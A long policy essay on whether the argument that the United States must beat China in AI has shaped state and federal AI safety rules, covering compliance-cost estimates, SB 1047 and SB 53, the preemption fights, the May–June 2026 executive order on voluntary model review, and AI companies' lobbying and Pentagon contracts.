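Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated what California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would cost developers. These laws require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test their models for abilities that could cause mass casualties, and report the results. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, at about $5m and $15m. He allowed $25m for OpenAI to do the same work, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25bn to $75bn. On those figures, testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost of training.

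People at AI companies told him that the true figure was about ten times higher, or 1 per cent, once he counted staff, complexity and delay. He added another 1 per cent for the rules that campaigners would probably ask for next, such as outside audits. With ten times China's computing power, American companies could still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2 per cent increase in cost shortens it by log(1.02)/log(10), or just under 1 per cent, which is three to six days.

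Alexander considers the objection that he may be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there may be ten such rules. If ten rules each raised the cost of training by 10 per cent, compounded, training would cost 2.6 times as much, and the tenfold advantage would fall to less than fourfold. That would be a serious loss, but it would require him to be wrong on both counts, and he thinks that selling advanced chips to China would do far more damage than any safety law under discussion.

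His estimate is weaker on delay. He converts delay into a share of training costs, but a company that has to wait for permission cannot always make up the lost time by spending more.

### A 90-day review against the lead

A draft executive order from May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days to examine advanced models before release, if their developers volunteered them. The order Trump signed in June cut this to 30 days, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The effect of a review on the United States' lead depends on what the developer does while it waits.

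The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every new frontier model is reviewed, that each review takes the full three months, and that Chinese developers continue at their usual speed.

| | Starting from a three-month lead | Starting from an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Only public release waits:** lead among released models | none | 5 months |
| **Only public release waits:** lead inside the laboratories | 3 months | 8 months |
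| **Development waits too:** lead after one review | none | 5 months |
| **Development waits too:** lead after three reviews | China 6 months ahead | China 1 month ahead |

If a three-month government review delays only a model's release, the company can start on its next model in the meantime. Customers get every model three months late, but the delay does not grow. If development also stops during each review, the company loses another three months every time, and even an eight-month lead is gone by the end of the third review.

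The first case matters most to people who, like Sriram Krishnan, measure success by market share. Customers who can choose between equally good American and Chinese models may well take the cheaper one. Someone who wants the United States to reach AGI first should care more about the lead inside the laboratories, which a review of finished models does not affect. But developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a rule that also barred a company from using the model internally would be closer to the second case.

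The illustration leaves out several things that would make a review less damaging to the American lead. Developers already test their models before release, so some of the 90 days would overlap with that work. Chinese companies that distil American models would also have to wait for those models. The illustration also leaves out costs, such as the loss of sales that would have helped pay for the next model, and the benefit of finding any dangerous flaws.

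Reviews could also take longer than planned. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) questioned whether CAISI had the staff for the work, and cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. They supported the draft order but called a 90-day window "a real cost in a fast-moving race".

### How small costs could grow

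Opponents of safety rules can argue that modest rules multiply, that voluntary ones become compulsory, and that the burden falls on companies too small to bear it. These arguments are stronger than the claim that any one law would make the United States lose its race with China.

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to regulate the developers of frontier models. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) calls the result an "emerging patchwork". The cost of complying with a patchwork depends on how much the laws differ. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled substantially on the other two, so a company that has written a safety plan for California can send much the same plan to Illinois. Complying with all three laws therefore costs much less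 than three times as much as complying with one. If fifty states passed laws with conflicting definitions, a single federal standard would save companies a lot of work.

In May, on the morning Trump was due to sign the draft order, David Sacks reportedly told him that voluntary review could become licensing in all but name, slow American developers and hand China the lead. The draft said it was not intended to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a voluntary programme can become a template for a compulsory one, and that officials who choose which "trusted partners" see a model early are also deciding who gains an advantage. A large customer might also insist on reviewed models, and no clause in an executive order could prevent that.

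State law offers some evidence that safety rules expand over time. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a requirement for outside audits, but this was removed after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), a report from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois then enacted a similar requirement. But an annual audit is much less restrictive than a licensing requirement, and the companies could argue against it at each stage.

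The point about small companies applies most strongly to rules on the use of AI. Abiri acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to restrain Wall Street, hit small banks hardest. About 90 per cent of them reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain mortgages and credit lines. Alexander sees a similar danger in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which would make schools, hospitals and businesses assess every year whether the AI they use to make decisions discriminates. They would also have to tell the people affected and let them appeal. A hospital might decide not to use AI rather than comply. If China's strategy is to put AI to work throughout its economy, such a law could harm the American position more than a test that only OpenAI and its largest competitors have to run.

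### What the companies accept in practice

SB 53 avoids much of that problem by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500m. Anthropic supported the bill and had proposed an early version of the exemption, according to *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025).

In that statement, published in October 2025, Amodei answered critics who said that state regulation could give China the lead. He argued that the real risk was selling China chips it could not make for itself, not "a single state law that only applies to the largest companies". He also said he would prefer one federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because the proposal offered no federal rules in their place, and the Senate had rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

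His answer works for SB 53 but doesn't address the objection that state laws accumulate, since a company may be worried about the tenth law rather than the first. He also chose a comparison that suited Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls anyway. The company's growth is better evidence. He reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen from $1bn to $7bn in nine months, during which it had voluntarily published safety commitments. Publishing them evidently did not stop it from competing, though a company can drop a voluntary commitment that becomes too expensive, which it can't do with a law.

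Illinois's SB 315 requires more. Developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. They must also pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed those plans. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The state can fine a company up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones.

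OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill in May 2026, the same month CAISI published its estimate of an eight-month lead. This was a considerable change for OpenAI. Fourteen months earlier, Chris Lehane had asked the White House to protect the company from state rules on frontier models, partly because, he argued, they helped China. Axios reported that he now praised "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws and, he told reporters, "you would de facto create a national standard".

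The trade association TechNet still objected. One of its representatives told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards for such audits exist, Capitol News Illinois reported. That is a fair criticism of the law's design, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised but will find it much harder to judge whether the company kept a promise to manage a risk "adequately".

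The support of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that laws like SB 315 would not make them lose their lead. They know their own compliance costs better than anyone in Congress does, and a company that expected an audit to put it behind DeepSeek would have had a strong reason to say so. Their support is weaker evidence of whether the law is strict enough. The maximum fine of $3m is less than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Axios also suggested that the companies accept similar state laws because they doubt that they can get a national one, so they may still prefer to avoid the compliance costs. Their support also does not extend to a compulsory review before every release, which could delay them much more.

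### Could rules help the United States compete?

In 2025, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, called the idea that regulation would make the United States lose the race with China a "fraud" spread by companies that wanted to make a profit, Axios reported. He had visited Silicon Valley that March, and an aide said that companies and investors there had told him that everything was worth it to win against China. Like them, Murphy wanted American companies to lead the market and American standards to govern AI, but he thought the country would probably achieve neither if the industry got its way.

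His accusation about motives does not show that rules would help. He also argued that the country should regulate AI from the start, as it had done with railways and the internet, but neither example supports this. Congress did not create a federal railway regulator until 1887, more than half a century after the first lines opened, and it chose to regulate the early internet lightly.

Other writers give reasons that are missing from his argument. Frazier and Rozenshtein think that large companies may hesitate to use the newest models if they cannot tell how risky the models are, so an orderly review could speed up adoption. They and Alexander expect that a disaster would lead to panicked rules much harsher than the present ones. Alexander thinks a law that halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe would probably be worth a 1 per cent rise in training costs. That is plausible, but nobody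 has shown that publishing safety plans reduces the chance by anywhere near half.

Alexander's more concrete example is model theft. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft by insiders or outsiders. Writing the report takes a few employees' time, while a Chinese spy who stole a finished frontier model could erase months of American advantage at once. But the law sets no minimum standard of protection, so a company can comply by accurately describing weak security.

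## Did the argument change government decisions?

Companies can be wrong about what a safety rule would cost and still persuade a president to drop it. Whether they have done so is hard to establish, because companies ask for a great deal and governments do a great deal, so some decisions will match some requests by chance. Four tests help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Companies or their allies asked for the decision beforehand and gave China as a reason.
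2. The decision came soon enough after the request for one to have led to the other.
3. The person who made the decision gave the same reason.
4. Other explanations are weaker.

Showing that a government decision matched a company's request in content and timing is easy. A stated reason is better evidence, though a politician may cite China to justify a decision made for other reasons. Comparing the argument with rival explanations usually matters most. All four tests concern the influence of the argument rather than that of the companies. A company may get its way through donations or a friend in the White House, and its claims about China may have played no part.

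### The veto of SB 1047

Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz used a website opposing SB 1047 to warn about China and urge Californians to contact their assembly members. OpenAI also opposed the bill in a letter, citing American competitiveness and national security and arguing that such rules should be left to the federal government. The legislature still passed the bill at the end of August.

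Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message didn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought rules should depend on where people use a model and for which decisions, and worried about holding back useful innovation. He rejected an argument close to OpenAI's, that California had no business regulating AI's effects on national security.

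The request and the timing are consistent with the argument having influenced Newsom, but his stated reason is not. He also had other reasons to be cautious. He noted in his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill. A governor worried only about jobs and tax revenue in his own state could have made the same decision.

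Newsom's decision a year later is further evidence against the China explanation. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law on the same companies, while critics were still warning that state rules would give China the lead. DeepSeek's R1 had by then made the Chinese threat look larger, so the change in the bill explains his change of mind better than events in China do.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

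In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to their main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. INCOMPAS, a trade association representing companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, lobbied for it, according to a Financial Times report summarised by AppleInsider. Its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, said the ban was right for American leadership and "equally important in the race against China".

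The House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May. The vote is weak evidence of whether Pickering persuaded anyone, because the ban was a tiny part of a bill about taxes. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known it contained the ban and was "adamantly opposed" to the ban.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz proposed a version of the ban under which states that regulated AI could lose federal money for rural broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected because her state had a law to protect musicians from AI imitations. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had argued that fifty sets of rules would make the United States "fall behind on AI", cast the only vote to keep it.

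The vote count exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost. But the ban's supporters needed only a simple majority under the Senate's budget rules, and they could not get enough votes from the chamber's 53 Republicans.

Tillis's remark combines two easily confused arguments. One is that the United States must stay ahead of China. The other is that complying with fifty different laws is expensive, which would be true even without a rivalry with China, and a senator could support the ban on cost grounds alone. The Computer & Communications Industry Association made a cost argument, claiming that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600bn, according to S&P Global (2025).

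In November, House leaders, with Trump's support, tried again to block state AI regulation through the annual defence bill, where an argument about a foreign rival should be persuasive. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the bill, citing scams, chatbots that feed delusions, and harm to children. In a letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), members of Congress reminded their leaders of the 99–1 vote. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called the measure "a subsidy to Big Tech", according to StateScoop. House leaders abandoned the attempt in early December.

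### Preemption by other means

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order against state AI laws without Congress, which had refused to preempt them days earlier. At the ceremony he gave the same reason the companies had. "There's only going to be one winner here," he said, and it would probably be the United States or China (quoted by LatestLY). OpenAI had asked for preemption nine months earlier and had cited China. The order therefore clearly meets the tests of request and stated reason. Its timing is also consistent with company influence, but Congress's refusal explains the date better than anything a company did.

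But an executive order cannot override state laws the way a statute can. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Trump's order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The task force can only ask a judge to strike down a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

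The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. In March 2026 it sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. By the end of November neither had produced a statute or a court ruling.

States kept regulating AI in the meantime, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described in June, and Illinois passed its audit law the following month. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House even told OpenAI it could seek state laws that the company liked. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that state regulation in itself would make the United States lose the race with China.

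Colorado is the most likely case of the argument changing a government decision. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement. Butler's group complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may well have hurried the legislature. But Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original law, and the state had already postponed it once, so Colorado might have weakened it without the lawsuits.

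In Congress, the leading bill in late 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require developers of large frontier models to publish safety frameworks and would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). This is much less than the ten-year ban INCOMPAS had wanted, since the block is shorter, covers a limited set of laws, and comes in exchange for federal duties. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Her version matters more than Trump's framework because Democrats take over the House in January.

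The industry has never agreed on preemption. OpenAI wanted a federal law to replace state ones, while Anthropic opposed overriding them unless the federal law was at least as strong, as Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) explained in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Legislators who heard that a state law would make the United States lose its lead could find a leading American developer on the other side of the debate.

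### What the companies got from the AI Action Plan

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and much of what follows resembles the comments that companies had sent in March. This makes the plan look at first like the argument's greatest success. The table compares the companies' main requests with the plan's text.

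| Request | Who had asked | What the plan contained |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for data centres | OpenAI, Google | Exemptions from environmental review, and a possible nationwide wetlands permit |
| More use of AI in government | OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, especially in the military |
| Support for open models | Meta | Yes |
| Tests of powerful models for security risks | Anthropic | Yes, in partnership with developers |
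| Firmer enforcement of chip controls | Scale AI, Anthropic | Yes, including a proposal to check where chips are |
| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | No, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award money |
| Protection from liability | OpenAI | No, but a review of federal consumer cases opened under Biden |
| Fair use for AI training | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Nothing |

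Trump's officials left copyright out of the plan, and the issue remained with the courts. The omission is revealing because OpenAI had relied on the China argument most heavily for its copyright request. Trump himself agreed with the company in his speech on the day he presented the plan, saying that nobody could build a successful AI programme while paying for every book and article, and that China was not doing so.

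OpenAI also cited competition with China when it asked the government to adopt AI faster, but only briefly, in its summary. The plan still called for faster government purchasing of AI, much as the company had asked. A handful of requests can't establish a general rule, but in these cases the companies' success had little to do with how hard they pressed the rivalry. They did well where officials could act without taking something from an organised domestic group. Few Republicans opposed quicker wetlands permits, while writers, musicians and publishers had support in both parties.

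The plan also included measures that no company is known to have requested. One of them, a rule that the government should buy only language models free of "ideological bias", came from Trump's own politics.

The timing also makes it hard to show that the argument changed decisions. On 23 January 2025, seven weeks before OpenAI sent its comment, Trump ordered officials to write a plan to sustain American dominance in AI. He had revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, as his party's 2024 platform had promised. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so it can only have served as a justification afterwards. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, later said that R1 had proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

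The officials who wrote the plan needed little persuading. Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios had all come from the industry or its investors. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had each given $1m to Trump's inauguration fund, as had Sam Altman personally, according to Transformer. The money may have bought access, and the appointments probably mattered more than any submission. The plan took its title and opening line from the race argument, but there is little sign that the argument changed these officials' decisions.

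### The order Trump declined to sign

The events of May 2026 come closest to a controlled test because the text Trump rejected and the text he later signed are both public.

The debate began with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). Officials then argued for weeks over how the government should respond. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, wanted safety reviews like those for new drugs. Sources told Mitchell (2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*) that others wanted to require vetting for all new models or make it a condition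 of government contracts.

Compulsory review had been rejected by the time the draft executive order was ready. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text. Under the draft, developers could choose to give the government access to a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking abilities passed a classified threshold, for up to 90 days before they released it to other trusted partners. A separate clause stated that nothing in the section authorised a compulsory licence or permit.

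Trump was due to sign the AI order on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives around him. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still advised the president. Earlier that week, three officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter window, according to an account quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's abrupt reversal on popular AI policy caught insiders off guard*. On Wednesday night he began to raise objections. On Thursday morning he called Trump and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China, according to reports collected in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. He also feared that a voluntary review could one day become compulsory.

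*White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) reported, citing a senior White House official and two other people, that Sacks intervened before the White House postponed the order. Some executives were already on their way to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, and he said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker".

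Accounts differ on whether Musk and Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign the order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Silicon override* (2026) cited three people familiar with the calls, who said the technology leaders had warned of damage to an industry central to the American economy. Musk called the story false, writing that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta likewise said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. If they are telling the truth, the calls came too late to affect the decision, and the case for influence depends on Sacks.

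The industry was divided over the order. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary reviews. Some technology companies had lobbied to cut the window to 14 days, but a company could do that and still support the rest of the order. On the day, Trump sided with an adviser who made the race argument, and against two of the three leading American developers, which presumably also wanted to stay ahead of China.

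There are other explanations. One person told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". Another questioned why the Treasury should lead on software security instead of the agencies that usually do. Politico reported that the leading chief executives could not come and had planned to send deputies, which would have weakened the photo opportunity. This scheduling problem might explain the postponement but not the change in the text.

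### What changed in twelve days

On 2 June Trump signed the order without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost word for word the draft he had refused. It cuts the window for government access from 90 days to 30. The other changes are small, such as naming the commerce secretary alongside the standards agency he oversees. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* also identifies the shorter window as the only notable difference.

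Sacks's allies credited him with more. Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said he had secured the voluntary framework and the restriction to advanced models, and had pushed for the ban on compulsory licensing. All three were already in the May draft, so the phone call cannot have produced them, though he may have won them in earlier negotiations.

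The intervention therefore delayed the order by 12 days and cut the maximum length of the voluntary review by 60 days. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* treated the outcome as a victory for Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had revived the proposal with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It also noted that Bessent could now explore a similar framework with China.

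Officials' earlier decision to abandon Hassett's idea of drug-style approval mattered more than the phone call, which some people treat as the moment when industry defeated regulation. Wiles had answered Hassett on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", an argument about favouring some companies over others that has nothing to do with China.

Sacks's fear about voluntary reviews proved partly right. Gao reported that within weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic take its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of June, OpenAI followed a government request to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, and officials approved some customers one by one. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gao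 that a company could hardly refuse to cooperate once the White House saw a model as a security risk.

The government's power to restrict models came from other laws and its general leverage, so a shorter window in the June order did not prevent these restrictions. They also suggest that Trump's government would accept delay when officials thought a particular model was dangerous, despite fears of losing the lead over China. It held back the best American models from two leading companies in the same month that Trump signed a text praising the refusal to "stifle this innovation".

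The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the delay. The framework left out open-weight models. On 29 September, Trump and leading chief executives agreed to voluntary standards that included independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Two weeks earlier, he had mocked the idea that AI needed guardrails. He still objected to compulsory rules, but he accepted more oversight than his remarks about China in May had suggested he would.

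### What voters think

Trump's caution in May was unpopular even in his own party. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, published the day after the postponement, 79 per cent favoured government tests of AI models before release and 87 per cent favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and its choice of questions may have raised these figures. But Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had asked Trump for compulsory tests that week, which suggests that the support was real.

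In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of campaigners for a pause. CSIS also concluded from the polls that Americans overwhelmingly prefer federal regulation, even if it somewhat hinders innovation.

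The polls do not show whether voters accept the race argument, because someone may be happy for AI to develop more slowly and still object if China then overtakes the United States. A proper test would ask a random half of respondents about safety rules alone, ask the other half the same question with the warning about China, and compare the answers. Without that comparison, the polls show only that voters do not share the companies' priorities when nobody reminds them of China. They also do not show how much voters care, and a politician can safely ignore an opinion that decides few votes.

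### When the argument works

| Decision | Companies or allies asked, citing China | Timing fits | Decision-maker gave that reason | Rival explanations weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Congress considers a ban on state AI laws (2025) | Yes | Congress refused | Some supporters did | Congress refused |
| Trump signs an order against state AI laws (December 2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
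| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Yes, for many of its parts | Partly: Trump had already set the aim | Yes | No |
| Trump postpones the order on frontier models (May 2026) | Yes, through Sacks | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The May postponement is the strongest case of the argument changing a decision, and it shows what makes the argument more likely to succeed. One man could make the decision in a morning. He already disliked regulation, and he heard the warning from someone he trusted. The officials who disagreed had no chance to reply until later, and when they did, they recovered most of what they had lost.

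The argument did worst in Congress, where its supporters needed a majority and each member could ask who would be harmed. Blackburn was concerned about musicians, the attorneys general about children and fraud victims, and DeSantis about his state's powers. These were definite losses to people politicians knew, while the promised gain was a slightly better chance of winning a contest with no agreed definition of victory.

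Companies can also use the argument much more easily to stop a measure than to get one passed. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. His stated reason is the same as the companies'. But neither party had united behind a plan for AI, several safety bills had stalled for lack of support, and Congress lets most bills die whatever their subject. The companies that wanted no federal safety law might therefore have succeeded without mentioning China.

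## How company rivalry became tied to state rivalry

When a company tells officials that AI will decide the contest with China, its own success starts to look like a national interest, which gives them a reason to provide it with contracts, electricity and protection from competitors. But officials who believe that a private company holds a decisive technology also have a reason to control it. Palantir and Scale AI have mostly enjoyed the benefits, while Anthropic has twice been subject to controls.

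### What Scale AI asked for

The letter behind Scale AI's newspaper advertisement of January 2025 shows how a company can present its own business as a national need. Alexandr Wang began with the danger, warning Trump that the United States was in "a new kind of technological arms race" and might fall behind and stay there. Scale AI then set out five steps towards victory:

1. Shift government AI spending towards computing power and data, and outspend China on putting AI to use.
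2. Set up a task force to review the rules that affect the AI workforce.
3. Make every federal agency "AI-ready" by 2027, mainly by putting its data in order.
4. Produce the cheapest energy in the world.
5. Test frontier models, look for gaps in existing rules and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards.

Wang wrote that leading technology companies put about 60 per cent of their AI investment into computing power, 30 per cent into data and 10 per cent into algorithms, while the government put roughly 90 per cent into algorithms. By his figures, at most 10 per cent of the government's AI money went to data, Scale's main business. Matching the companies' split would at least triple government spending on data, even without a larger budget. The plan for AI-ready agencies would create more data work, and Scale also sells tools for testing models.

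Wang may still have been right. An agency with badly organised records can't do much with AI, and Albergotti, who interviewed him, thought it a "huge mistake" to dismiss such proposals as self-interested hype. But Wang's description of the race suited his company. In testimony to a House committee that April, Wang (2025) said that the United States led on computing power, the two countries were tied on algorithms and China led on data. Of the three, data was Scale's business. In January he had told Albergotti that the US government had far more data than the Chinese Communist Party in many areas, including national security. Both statements can be true if the American data is poorly organised, a problem that Scale is paid to fix.

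### Contracts

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, makes even less distinction between company and country. Transformer quotes him as saying that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". The "we" could mean the United States or Palantir.

Both companies have won large Pentagon agreements. Palantir's terms come from DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025), the U.S. Army (2025) and Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). Scale's terms come from Harris (2026), the head of its defence business, in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*.

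| Company | Date | Agreement | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | May 2024 | Maven Smart System, software for directing military operations | $480m over five years |
| Palantir | May 2025 | Higher limit for Maven | nearly $1.3bn, through 2029 |
| Palantir | July 2025 | Army agreement replacing 75 contracts | $10bn over up to ten years |
| Scale AI | September 2025 | Data, models and software for any part of the Pentagon | $100m |
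| Scale AI | May 2026 | Higher limit for the same agreement | $500m |
| Palantir | Reported August 2026 | Further use of its software until March 2027 | $243.9m |

These are limits on what the Pentagon may spend, and the Army's announcement says that the $10bn does not commit it to spend anything. A better measure is the $3.2bn that, according to Defense One, the federal government has committed to Palantir through contracts since 2024, about half of it without competition. In the second quarter of 2026, federal contracts brought in $809m, more than two-fifths of the company's revenue.

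The requests and the contracts are on record, but the connection between them is an inference. Scale's first agreement came eight months after the advertisement, and Harris attributes the later increase to demand from the armed services. She has an interest in saying so, but Scale had also won a large Pentagon deal in 2022, long before the advertisement. Growing use is an even simpler explanation in Palantir's case. By May 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as in January, and officials told DefenseScoop that they had raised the limit to meet demand. The race argument may have had more effect on the overall budget. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800m in 2021 to $1.8bn in 2024, according to Transformer, while both companies were citing China to press for an increase.

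Contracts can also make a company as important to the nation as it claims to be. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command already used Palantir's Maven when the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, decided to give it stable long-term funding. If Palantir failed now, the armed forces would have a serious problem whether or not Karp had been right about China.

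### People who changed sides of the table

David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI before he became Trump's chief adviser on AI. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, has advised Karp. Vice President JD Vance once worked for a venture capital firm run by Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, who spent $15m backing Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Transformer lists these ties along with those of Sriram Krishnan, who came from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who came from Scale AI.

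Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, where he was one of several officials behind the export controls on chips. He then joined Anthropic and has asked Congress on its behalf to tighten the controls. Anthropic also hired Ben Buchanan, another architect of the controls, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute.

The jobs are documented, but their effect on policy is much harder to establish. Chhabra favoured chip controls before Anthropic hired him, so the company may have hired someone who already agreed with it. Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, before he joined Scale. Sacks's phone call about the May 2026 order is the best evidence that one man's access changed a decision, but it doesn't show that his investments shaped his advice.

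Such ties can also hurt a company. Kahn (2026) describes in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* how Anthropic antagonised Trump's advisers by hiring Biden's officials. Anthropic later hired Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, and a lobbying firm with good Republican connections.

### China as a weapon against American competitors

A company can use the argument that the United States is in a race with China to take customers or money from another American company, because it can choose which part of the industry to present as vital to the country. Nvidia chooses chipmaking, and Anthropic chooses frontier models. In their dispute over chip sales, each can therefore say that the other's preferred policy would help China, and each would gain financially if the US government agreed.

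Policy on Chinese open models also affects competition between American developers of closed and open models. OpenAI and Anthropic lose business to any good model that customers can download for free, whether it comes from a Chinese company or from Meta. A rule meant to contain Chinese open models could easily burden American ones too, for example by requiring developers to prove they can withdraw a dangerous release. If the US government instead backs American open models as the answer to Chinese ones, as Meta and Nvidia want, the closed developers stand to lose customers.

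It is well documented that these positions match the companies' interests, but not that the companies intended to harm a domestic competitor. The dispute over the open-weights letter counts against assuming they did, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter and Dario Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models.

Sacks has long made a related accusation of regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to serve the industry they are meant to govern. In 2023, according to Kahn, he warned on his podcast that the leading developers would ask for rules that only they could meet. In office, he made the accusation against Anthropic. The accusation is very effective when combined with the race argument, because a supporter of safety rules then seems to be helping both China and the largest American companies. It fits some proposals better than others. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported,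 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m, so most of the burden falls on Anthropic and its largest competitors rather than on the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

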